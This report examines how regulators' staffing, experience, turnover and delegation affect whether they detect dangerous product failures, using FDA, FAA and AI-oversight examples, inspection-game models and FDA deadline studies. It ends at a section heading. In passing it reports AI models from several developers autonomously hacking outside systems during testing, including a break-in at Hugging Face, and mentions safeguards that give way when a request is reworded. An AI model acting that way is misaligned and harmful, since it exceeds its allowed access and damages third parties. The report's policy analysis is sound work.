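# Regulator staffing and the detection of AI product failures

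## How regulators find product failures, and who does the looking

Product-safety regulators are public bodies that check whether products are safe enough to use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees road vehicles. Since 2023, Britain, the United States and the European Union have added bodies that examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. All of these bodies employ lawyers, policy officials and administrators as well as technical staff, who can examine a product's design, data, code or behaviour themselves. Researchers have long asked whether the number, experience and turnover of technical staff affect how often regulators miss dangerous failures, and whether it matters that manufacturers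 do much of the certifying themselves. They have mostly studied products other than AI, and the evidence on AI is much thinner.

More staff can help a regulator find a dangerous defect in an infusion pump, an aircraft's control software or an AI model only if those staff have access to the product. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were still being tested, so OpenAI's own engineers had the first chance to see the problem coming, and officials in Brussels had almost no chance. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Until 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office could deal with developers only informally, according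 to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), so even ten times the staff would not have given it the right to examine the models.

### What counts as a missed failure

A missed failure is a dangerous defect that was present in the product but that the regulator's checks did not find before it caused harm or someone else found it. If a software update introduces a fault after approval, the reviewers who passed the earlier version did not miss it, although the officials who monitor products in use may have. Any tally of missed failures is a minimum because it leaves out defects that no one has found. Figures on recalls, which are corrections or removals of marketed products because of a defect or violation, are even harder to interpret, since a rise may mean that products got worse or that the regulator got better at finding faults.

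AI product failures include wrong outputs, unsafe autonomous behaviour and safeguards that do not hold. A program that reads medical scans produces a wrong output if it marks a scan with a tumour as clear. The Hugging Face break-in was one of several cases of unsafe autonomous behaviour. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that each hacked third parties during testing. A safeguard fails when, for example, a developer trains a model to refuse help with building a weapon, but the model gives that help once a user rewords the request.

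The main aviation case is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose automatic flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Engineers wrote the software's rules by hand and it learned nothing from data, so the case doesn't show how hard it is to test a system that does learn. It is still informative because the official inquiries reconstructed in detail who examined the design, who employed those people and what information reached the regulator. Those questions apply to any complex product whose maker knows far more about it than the government does. If anything, flight software is easier to examine than a frontier model, because examiners can compare its behaviour with written requirements, and nobody has an equivalent document for most of what a frontier model can do.

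### Four points at which someone can catch a defect

The maker tests its product first and is usually best placed to find a fault. Its engineers have the design files, the source code, the records of earlier failed tests and as much time as management allows. They also work for the company that pays for any delay. The regulator's technical staff take no direct part in these tests, though they may write the standards that the tests have to meet. A maker that expects competent scrutiny later also has a reason to test harder now. In the United States, AI policy relies heavily on makers' own testing. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised strong internal controls,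 an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The auditor would examine the company's procedures, but the accord's terms don't specify whether it would also examine a model.

In premarket review, a regulator examines a product before the maker may sell it. The regulator's technical staff matter most directly here, because a defect that the maker overlooked or played down gets through unless a reviewer notices it. Reviewers seldom repeat the maker's work. At the FDA, for example, they mostly read the test reports and clinical data that the company submits, and ask for more when something looks wrong or incomplete.

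Some frontier models undergo pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates them before public release. This resembles premarket review in its timing. The US government's testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

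This testing is limited in two ways. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's remit concentrates on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so a model that gives bad medical advice falls largely outside it. NIST also notes that developers frequently give evaluators versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This is a sensible way to learn what a model can do, but it does not test whether the safeguards on the public version work.

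Some regulators have private parties do part of the checking. Under delegation, the regulator authorises a manufacturer's employees, or another private party, to make compliance findings on its behalf. The FAA delegates tasks such as approving new aircraft designs and certifying components, and in 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme to standardise how it oversees the companies that do this work. A third-party auditor, by contrast, is a private examiner separate from both the manufacturer and the regulator.

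Regulators that delegate product examination still need technical staff, because supervising the people who do the examining is hard to do well without knowing the product. *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, a 2015 audit of the FAA's delegation programme by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, found that FAA inspectors and engineers lacked adequate guidance and tools for focusing on the riskiest work. It also found that the agency did too little to oversee certification staff at companies supplying parts to other manufacturers. The FAA fully accepted six of the audit's nine recommendations and partly accepted the other three.

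AI also has third-party checks, but developers arrange most of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. That is overstated, because CAISSI also conducts evaluations, though it needs developers' consent to evaluate models that are not yet public.

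Post-market surveillance is the search for defects in products already in use, through reports, complaints, inspections and investigations. Much of the raw information comes from outside the regulator, from hospitals, pilots, drivers, or manufacturers that are legally required to report. The regulator's technical staff separate patterns from noise and work out their causes. When there are too few of them, reports pile up and the detection lag (the time between a product's release and the regulator learning of a defect in it) grows. The EU has built the part of such a system that receives reports about AI. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the AI Office's complaint tool, whistleblower tool and reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. How many defects are found through these channels will depend on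 the reports that arrive and the staff available to read them.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during the maker's own tests, so a review just before public release would have come too late to prevent it. For AI agents that can act on outside systems during development, an outside check may have to come well before launch to be useful.

### What each body may demand, and what it may stop

Regulators differ considerably in which of these checks the law lets them carry out. The widest gap is between premarket review and self-certification, where the manufacturer declares that its product complies and can sell it without approval. US road vehicles are self-certified, so detecting their failures depends almost entirely on the maker's own tests and post-market surveillance.

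| Regime | Before sale or release | What the body may demand | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Review of most medium- and high-risk devices; most low-risk ones are exempt | Test results, clinical data where needed, further information, factory inspections | Yes, by refusing clearance or approval; it can also order recalls |
| FAA, aircraft | Certification of each new design, with many findings delegated | Design data, analyses, ground and flight tests | Yes, by withholding the certificate; it can also ground aircraft in service |
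| NHTSA, road vehicles | None; the maker self-certifies | Records and answers during an investigation; it also buys and tests some vehicles | No; it can order a recall afterwards |
| CAISSI, frontier models (US) | Testing under voluntary agreements | Nothing beyond what the developer agrees to | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, frontier models | Testing by agreement | Nothing beyond what the developer agrees to | No |
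| EU AI Office, general-purpose models | No approval step | Documents, and access to the model, including source code | Not through an approval step; it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

The US government chose the American arrangement for AI deliberately. Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", but the executive order Trump signed in June 2026 expressly rules out any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", and participating developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them.

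The NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch the agency's errors. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, since they don't depend on developers for money. Outsiders would struggle to judge the tests at present, because the White House had not published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It settled the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026).

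Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws.

The British institute also has no legal right of entry, and the two centres sometimes pool their staff. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack.

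The EU has the most extensive legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to require documents from developers, evaluate their models itself or through independent experts, and require fixes. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that Brussels could in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

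The effect of a staff shortage also depends on whether the agency can block a release. An FDA or FAA office with too few reviewers can make the manufacturer wait, so the shortage may cause delays, shallower reviews, or both. CAISI cannot hold a model back, so if its evaluators run out of time, the model comes out anyway, and they do the remaining tests after release or not at all.

### What "staffing" can mean

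Headcount is the figure that agencies publish and journalists quote. For example, the EU unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Headcount is a crude measure of detection because it doesn't separate staff who can test a model from those who draft guidance, or account for how much there is to test.

Hours per product are a more useful measure, and they depend on headcount, workload and the deadline. The FAA's staffing model in 2015 lacked detailed data on some of what determines the work of overseeing delegated companies, including company size and project complexity, so the agency could not reliably tell whether it had enough engineers. Deadlines can matter as much as hiring. An earlier draft of the June 2026 order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final text cut that to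 30. That reduced the most time a team of ten could spend on a model from 900 person-days to 300.

Examiners' specialist skills limit which defects they can find. A structural engineer will probably not spot a fault in flight software, even with unlimited time, and a clinician may not notice that developers tested a diagnostic program on the same patients whose scans they used to train it. If nobody on the team knows how to look for a defect, the detection probability (the chance that a check finds a defect that is present) stays near zero however many people without that knowledge the regulator adds.

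Experience here means time spent doing this particular work. An examiner who has seen a hundred submissions knows where earlier products went wrong and which reassuring phrases tend to hide a gap in the data. But long experience might also dull an examiner's attention or make them too comfortable with a familiar company, so its effect needs to be measured.

Turnover, the share of staff who leave in a given period, can weaken an office even when headcount stays the same, because departing staff take their experience with them. Suppose an office has 40 people with an average of eight years' experience. If ten people with average experience leave and ten with none replace them, headcount is still 40, but average experience drops to six years. Some of the remaining 30 will also spend part of their time training the new staff instead of reviewing products.

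Researchers rarely observe all of these at once. Many rely on natural experiments, which use changes that weren't made for research to separate cause from coincidence. A study of a review deadline measures the effect of hours, while a study of an office move that led people to quit measures the combined effect of turnover and lost experience, so their policy lessons differ. If reviewers who are short of time let more dangerous products through, that is a good reason to give them more time, but a much weaker reason to expect twenty new graduates to find what a departing specialist would have found.

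## What models of inspection predict about staff numbers, turnover and delegation

Economists and operations researchers have modelled inspection for decades, and their models make fairly definite predictions about what happens when a regulator loses staff or delegates work to the manufacturer. These predictions depend heavily on how the manufacturer is assumed to behave. In the simplest models, the product is already finished, and a reviewer either finds its defect or misses it. In others, the manufacturer knows how limited the inspection is and adjusts its behaviour in response. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative and do not describe any real agency.

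### Hours, experience and turnover

Suppose a reviewer spends h hours on a file that contains one dangerous defect. If each hour gives the reviewer the same small chance, λ (lambda), of finding the defect, the chance of missing it shrinks by the same proportion every hour. After h hours it is exp(−λh), so the detection probability is 1 − exp(−λh). A reviewer who knows where such products tend to fail has a higher λ than one who doesn't. The formula comes from search theory. According to *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), search theory began in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group during the Second World War, when the group needed an efficient way to find hostile submarines.

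With λ at 0.01, a reviewer who has 150 hours misses 22 percent of defects. If the office loses 22 percent of its reviewers but must get through the same number of files by the same deadlines, each file gets 117 hours and the miss rate rises to 31 percent. The number of missed defects therefore rises by 39 percent, nearly double the percentage cut in staff. The FDA has lost technical staff in recent years, but this example is not an estimate of the effect of that loss.

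The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of turnover. Suppose newcomers with a λ of 0.005 handle a fifth of the files. A newcomer with 150 hours misses 47 percent of defects, which raises the office's average miss rate to 27 percent. If the experienced reviewers also spend a tenth of their hours training the newcomers, the average rises to 30 percent, almost as high as after the staff cut.

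| Illustrative office | Hours per file | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full staff, all experienced | 150 | 22% |
| 22% fewer staff, all experienced | 117 | 31% |
| Full staff, newcomers on a fifth of files | 150 | 27% |
| The same, with experienced staff also training newcomers | 135 (experienced), 150 (newcomers) | 30% |
| 22% fewer staff and newcomers on a fifth of files, no time for training | 117 | 36% |

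Time spent on training is worthwhile only if new staff stay long enough to use what they learn. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) studies a general version of this problem, in which a searcher must divide effort between looking for an object and getting better at looking. An office with a deadline next month will be tempted to spend all its staff time on inspection and none on training.

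### When extra staff add little

In the formula, extra hours per file have diminishing returns. Going from 150 to 183 hours lowers the miss rate by 6 percentage points, but adding the same 33 hours to 300 lowers it by only 1.4 points. Other modellers often make a similar assumption. In *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), for instance, each additional unit of inspection resources raises the detection probability by no more than the one before.

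When nobody in the office can recognise a defect, its λ is zero and extra hours will not help find it. Suppose a tenth of all defects are of this kind, perhaps because they are in software that no reviewer knows how to examine. With 150 hours per file, the office misses 30 percent of all defects. Doubling the hours lowers that to 14 percent, but no number of extra hours will bring it below 10 percent. A specialist who could examine that part of each file with a λ of 0.01 would, in 150 hours, reduce these missed defects from 10 percent of all defects to about 2 percent.

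Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, derive a formula of the same exponential kind for tests of AI models. They place a model's dangerous capabilities on a scale from 0 to 10 and ask how likely evaluators are to notice when it passes a threshold of 5. They compare two testing programmes, one four times as sensitive as the other. If both test evenly along the whole scale, even the weaker one has slightly less than a 10 percent chance of never noticing. Its expected detection lag is 1.5 steps of AI progress, against 0.5 for the stronger one. If tests are sparser above 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to design new ones, the weaker programme's chance of never noticing rises to 40 percent, while the stronger one's is about 10 percent. If the threshold lies above the point where tests become sparse, both programmes miss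 it more than 80 percent of the time, and the stronger one's greater sensitivity lower down the scale doesn't help. These figures are illustrative too, and the researchers assume that tests never give false alarms and that danger fits on a single scale. Real evaluators face many kinds of danger at once, so gaps in coverage are probably harder to see than in this model.

How an office should divide scarce hours depends on how quickly a review becomes productive. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector watching two firms. If each hour adds less than the one before, the inspector should spread the effort over both. If later hours add more than early ones, the inspector should pick one firm at random and concentrate on it. Suppose cuts leave an office with an average of 75 hours per file. Under the original formula, spreading the hours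 evenly misses 47 percent of defects, while giving half the files 150 hours and the rest nothing misses 61 percent. But if a reviewer needs the first 50 hours to understand the design, spreading evenly misses 78 percent and concentrating misses 68 percent. Flight software and frontier models are probably closer to this second case, which would make a brief look at everything a poor use of a small team.

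*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that regulators should improve detection or targeting instead of adding auditors. Its example is an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three annual audits. The formula multiplies the share of controls inspected by the detection rate, so a proportional increase in either has the same effect. A perfect auditor who still inspected 8 controls would catch 40 percent of deficiencies per audit, while enough auditors of the present quality to inspect all 20 would catch 80 percent. The book's conclusion therefore depends on its claim that automated checks cost almost nothing to add. That may hold for privacy controls, which software can often test, but it is less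 plausible for a new aircraft. The three-year figure also assumes that an auditor who overlooked a deficiency one year is no less likely to spot it the next.

### Delegation and the honesty of reports

Under delegation, the manufacturer's employees (the delegates) find a defect with probability d and report a defect they find with probability r. The regulator re-examines a share s of their work and detects a defect there with probability p. The delegates fail to find or report a defect with probability 1 − dr, and the regulator fails to catch it with probability 1 − sp. If the two failures are independent, the miss rate, or the probability that a defect gets past both, is (1 − dr)(1 − sp).

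Delegates usually know the product better than officials do, so this example sets d at 0.85. It assumes the regulator re-examines a fifth of their work with p at 0.78, the figure for an experienced reviewer with 150 hours. If the delegates report everything they find, the miss rate is 13 percent. The regulator would miss 22 percent if it reviewed every file itself, and it would need far more public employees.

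Suppose that managers press the delegates to keep a project on schedule, as some Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA said theirs did. If the delegates report only 60 percent of the defects they find, the miss rate rises to 41 percent. To get back to 13 percent, the regulator would have to re-examine 95 percent of the delegates' work, which would largely defeat the purpose of delegating it. With these numbers, delegation beats direct review only while delegates report at least 87 percent of the defects they find.

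The regulator's staffing has little effect in this formula. Halving the re-examined share to a tenth raises the miss rate from 13 to 14 percent when the delegates are honest, and from 41 to 45 percent when they are under pressure. An agency could let its oversight staff shrink for years and notice almost no change, as long as the reports stayed honest. But the formula treats r as fixed. In practice, a delegate may find it easier to report bad news if a competent official will read the work, and the official's main contribution could well be to keep r high.

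Which fifth the regulator picks also matters. In *Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018), 52.3 percent of the restaurants flagged by a machine-learning system were unsafe, compared with 22.7 percent of those inspected routinely. If a regulator's sample were twice as likely as a random one to include the defective work, the miss rate with pressured delegates would fall from 41 to 34 percent without any new hires. However, manufacturers may learn to evade a selection rule they can predict. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), a field study of illegal fish sales, found that vendors cheated inspectors more easily when visits followed a predictable schedule.

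The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the formula. Delegates and officials often have the same training and read the same test data, and some officials used to work for the manufacturer. Suppose again that a tenth of defects are of a kind that neither group would recognise, and that the overall values of d and p are unchanged. With honest delegates and a one-fifth sample, the miss rate is 14 percent instead of 13. If the regulator re-examines everything, the formula gives a miss rate of 3 percent, but the actual rate is 11 percent. So the more an agency relies on repeated checks, the more the formula overstates their value. A second examiner with a different background may find more than a diligent one with the same background as the first.

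Jean Tirole's 1986 model of hierarchy helps explain why r falls. Its principal, supervisor and agent correspond here to the regulator, the delegate and the manufacturer. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence about the agent, which it can hide but can't forge. The agent loses money if the evidence comes out, so it is willing to pay for silence, and the principal can prevent this only by making disclosure worth at least as much to the supervisor. Under delegation, the reward for silence can be a salary, a promotion or the goodwill of colleagues rather than a bribe, and all of these come from the manufacturer. The regulator doesn't pay the delegates, so it has to encourage disclosure through other things it controls, such as their authorisation and any legal protection against dismissal.

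An agent can also collude with a supervisor before the supervisor has found anything, by paying the supervisor to stop monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to this case. This kind of collusion would lower d as well as r in the delegation formula, and it would be harder to prove because there would be no suppressed report for an investigator to find.

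Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, model a market of private regulators paid by the government to oversee AI companies. The companies see how much effort a regulator has invested before deciding how safe to be. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails in the model, because if good regulators frighten companies into behaving safely, they earn no bounties to cover their costs. The researchers recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found, which only works if someone in government can tell what they missed.

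### Deterrence, fines and the memory of firms

A manufacturer that expects scrutiny may remove a defect before any inspector arrives. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats breaking the law as an economic choice that people make when they expect to gain more from it than from their other options. Suppose a company would save $2 million by skipping required safety tests, but would face a 20 percent chance of being caught and fined $15 million. The expected fine is $3 million, so the company runs the tests. If staff cuts at the regulator halve the chance of detection, the expected fine drops to $1.5 million and the company skips the tests.

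Raising the fine to 30 million would restore the original incentive and cost the government much less than rehiring inspectors. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the average outcome, society does best with a tiny chance of detection and an enormous fine. He did not think real offenders were like this. Studies of serious crimes suggested that offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and for such people the best policy in his model includes a substantial chance of getting caught.

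The argument for few inspectors and large fines has two further weaknesses when applied to product safety. First, laws cap fines, and a company can't pay more than it has. If a small AI developer faces the EU's maximum fine of 15 million euros and could save 3 million by breaking the rules, it has a financial reason to comply only if the chance of detection is above 20 percent. Second, the threat of a fine does little about defects the manufacturer doesn't know about, except by encouraging it to look harder.

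In Becker's model the government sets the chance of detection, whereas in an inspection game the inspector is also a player and audits only when it seems worthwhile. Suppose a violation gains a firm 2 and the fine is 10, while an audit costs the inspector 1 and catching a violator is worth 5. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behavior, the inspector audits 20 percent of the time and the firm violates 20 percent of the time. Doubling the fine halves the audit rate but leaves the violation rate unchanged, because less frequent auditing offsets the larger fine. Halving the cost of an audit, which better-trained staff might achieve, halves the violation rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls the effect of raising fines the "paradox of penalties". It also notes that higher penalties did reduce inspection in laboratory experiments, but that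 offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts, which partly supports Becker's intuition about fines.

The game assumes that the inspector has enough staff to audit as often as it likes. If it can manage only 15 percent, every firm that reasons this way will violate. Hiring enough people to get past 20 percent would deter these firms, and hiring more after that would deter nobody else.

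Firms also have to guess how much capacity a regulator has. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that cannot tell whether its inspector is functioning or permanently short of capacity. Each period without an audit makes a shortage seem more likely. Suppose an inspector short of capacity audits 10 percent of the time, and a functioning one working at full effort audits 40 percent of the time. If the firm starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the inspector is short of capacity, five periods without an audit will raise that estimate to 76 percent and lower its estimate of the next period's audit risk from 31 to 17 percent. Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough run without audits leads every firm that weighs up the risks to break the rules, even when a functioning inspector is working at full effort throughout.

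The silence needed can be extremely long when firms are patient, and an audit that finds nothing can interrupt the process because it shows that the inspector has capacity. Lukyanov also compares inspectors with the same average audit rate at the start and finds that, under further conditions, raising the minimum rate lowers expected losses. This gives some support to steady staffing over alternating hiring drives and vacancies, although the model doesn't include turnover.

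### When manufacturers choose what to submit

In premarket review, the manufacturer decides whether and when to apply. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can submit the product, abandon it, or pay for a further test whose result everyone can see. If the firm submits, the regulator accepts or rejects the product, applying a higher standard than the firm's. In the article, a Type I error is the approval of a product that falls below the regulator's standard.

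The model mainly predicts that the regulator is more likely to approve a weak product from a large firm after a short development, and from a small firm after a long one. If tests are expensive for a firm with a weak product, it will be tempted to submit after one lucky result, so the regulator distrusts early submissions from such firms and rejects more of them. Large, experienced firms can test more cheaply, which makes their early submissions more credible, and more of their weak products are approved. After a long development, a small firm that has paid for several costly trials seems to have real confidence in its product, so the regulator approves more of its submissions, including some bad ones.

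Carpenter and Ting could not observe errors directly, so they tested this by looking for signs of error in FDA-approved drugs. In one sample of 196 drugs, they measured how much the agency later had to revise the safety labelling. In another, of 1,071 drugs, they looked for withdrawals in other developed countries and for drugs that had never entered five or more of those markets. For large firms with long development times, greater experience was fairly consistently associated with fewer apparent errors. For short development times, the evidence was mixed, with statistically significant results in only some of the samples.

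Carpenter and Ting's model has no variable for staff, but one of their findings is relevant to staffing. A 1992 law made drug companies pay fees, and the FDA agreed to use the money to hire 600 examiners and to review drugs faster. Carpenter and Ting found that shorter approval times went with fewer errors, contrary to what critics had expected, although the result was statistically significant for only one of their two measures. They argue that when the process is cheaper and faster, a company's decision to apply is a weaker signal of quality, so the regulator trusts applications less. But the detection formula would predict fewer errors from the additional reviewers alone. Carpenter and Ting acknowledge that other changes in the same years, such as better technology for spotting hazards, could also account for the pattern.

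If firms know that reviewers are rushed, they may submit products that they would otherwise have abandoned. If the 22 percent staff cut also led firms to submit a tenth more defective files, reviewers would receive 110 for every 100 they received before, and would miss 34 instead of 22. They would miss 31 if the number of submissions stayed the same. Where testing is voluntary, as it is for frontier models in the United States and Britain, a developer that wants to conceal a defect can also decline to submit the model.

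### Why recall counts can mislead

These models differ on the value of additional staff. Increasing the staff of the illustrative review office by a fifth would cut its miss rate from 22 to 17 percent. The same increase in the staff who oversee honest delegates would have almost no effect. In the inspection game, it would have a large effect if it carried the audit rate past the threshold and none otherwise. The models also differ on fines, which replace inspectors in Becker's model but make them less active in the game. Only data can show which model fits a particular agency, and the most obvious data, the number of failures on record, can be misleading.

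Of 100 dangerous defects, the original office misses 22.3. If post-market surveillance later identifies 80 percent of those, 17.8 failures are recorded and 4.5 remain hidden. After staff cuts, reviewers miss 31 defects. If the cuts also affect the people who read complaints and investigate accidents, and surveillance then identifies only half of the missed defects, 15.5 failures are recorded and 15.5 remain hidden. Recorded failures fall by 13 percent while hidden ones more than triple. With these miss rates, the recorded number falls whenever surveillance after the cuts identifies less than about 57 percent of the defects on the market.

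The same distortion affects comparisons between countries. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws around the world, warns that the enforcement it could observe may be concentrated in places with stronger administrative and reporting capacity.

Agencies may also respond to these measures in unhelpful ways. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency whose overseer can see only some of its effort. The agency puts too much effort into the work the overseer can see and too little into the rest. The overseer in the model can only veto new regulations, so the model does not describe product review directly, but a similar incentive is easy to recognise there. A legislature can count the files an office closed and the days each one took, but it can't readily see whether the reviewer read the appendix with the failed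 tests.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing products that went through different reviews but the same surveillance afterwards. If one office monitors all the products and identifies 80 percent of the defects on the market, products that reviewers examined for 150 hours will have 17.8 recorded failures per 100 original defects, and those they examined for 117 hours will have 24.8. Both rates are still too low, but the products that received less review now correctly have the higher one.

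## Natural experiments: what happened when reviewers had less time or left

Three US agencies have unintentionally created natural experiments of this kind. Since 1992 the FDA has reviewed new drugs against deadlines, so it makes some decisions just before time runs out. The US Patent and Trademark Office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. In 1983 a regional office that supervised savings banks moved from Arkansas to Texas and lost most of its supervisors. In these cases the level of scrutiny changed for reasons that had little to do with how risky the products were, although patents and mortgages are very different from AI models.

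The patent study is the best evidence on reviewers' hours. The savings-bank study measures the effect of suddenly losing staff and experience together. The drug studies don't quite measure either, because they cover last-minute decisions at an agency whose staff was growing.

### Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which brought in company fees and extra examiners, also set deadlines of 12 months for a standard drug (10 after 1997) and six for a priority drug, one that improves significantly on existing treatments. If the agency missed the deadline for more than one drug in ten, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications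 Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The Act brought in reviewers and deadlines together, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Extra reviewers should catch more defects, but under a deadline they may miss some. A 2005 comparison by Ernst Berndt and colleagues found no significant difference in how often drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons. Perhaps neither change mattered, or they cancelled each other out. In 2008 the economist Mary Olson studied review speed itself and found that patients had more serious adverse reactions to drugs that were reviewed faster. That is also hard to interpret, because the FDA speeds up reviews of drugs for serious diseases, and the patients who take them are already sicker.

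In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked only at drugs from the fee era and compared those that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with the rest. The FDA had the extra reviewers for both groups, so headcount is unlikely to explain a difference between them. In the original figures, 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of the others. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label.

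FDA officials disputed the data. Carpenter admitted that the team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported the revised figures as 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others. The correction cut the difference from nearly fivefold to threefold. The revised percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, respectively, so misclassifying a few drugs can noticeably change the result.

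A larger follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first showed that the deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the Act. For standard drugs the peak came in month 12, and it moved to month 10 when the deadline did.

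The team then tracked 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Safety alerts were also more common. The odds estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95 percent ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

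These ratios don't isolate the effect of shorter reviews. Under the 10-month deadline, the FDA approved no standard drugs in the eighth or ninth month, so the drugs it approved just before the deadline were probably compared largely with drugs that missed it. The late drugs had longer reviews, but their makers may also have supplied more data. The drugs approved just before the deadline may also have been harder cases from the start. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by matching near-deadline drugs with drugs that had taken about as long to review before deadlines existed, and they found similar results.

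If the deadlines did cause harm, it may have happened at the very end of the review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise drug labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that after the deadlines were introduced, the FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisory committees before approving a drug. Some of the later warnings may therefore concern risks that reviewers had already noticed but didn't have time to get onto the label.

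In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the 2012 result. They argued that the dataset contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables. After they corrected the data and added those variables, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had already taken part in the dispute over the 2008 study.

Carpenter and colleagues found no version of their analysis in which drugs approved near the deadline did significantly better, so the disagreement is over whether the deadlines did harm or made no difference. Withdrawals are too rare for these data to settle it. The studies also can't show how much the new reviewers helped, even though the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Evidence from patent examination better supports the claim that hurried reviewers miss more defects.

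### Patent examiners whose hours shrank

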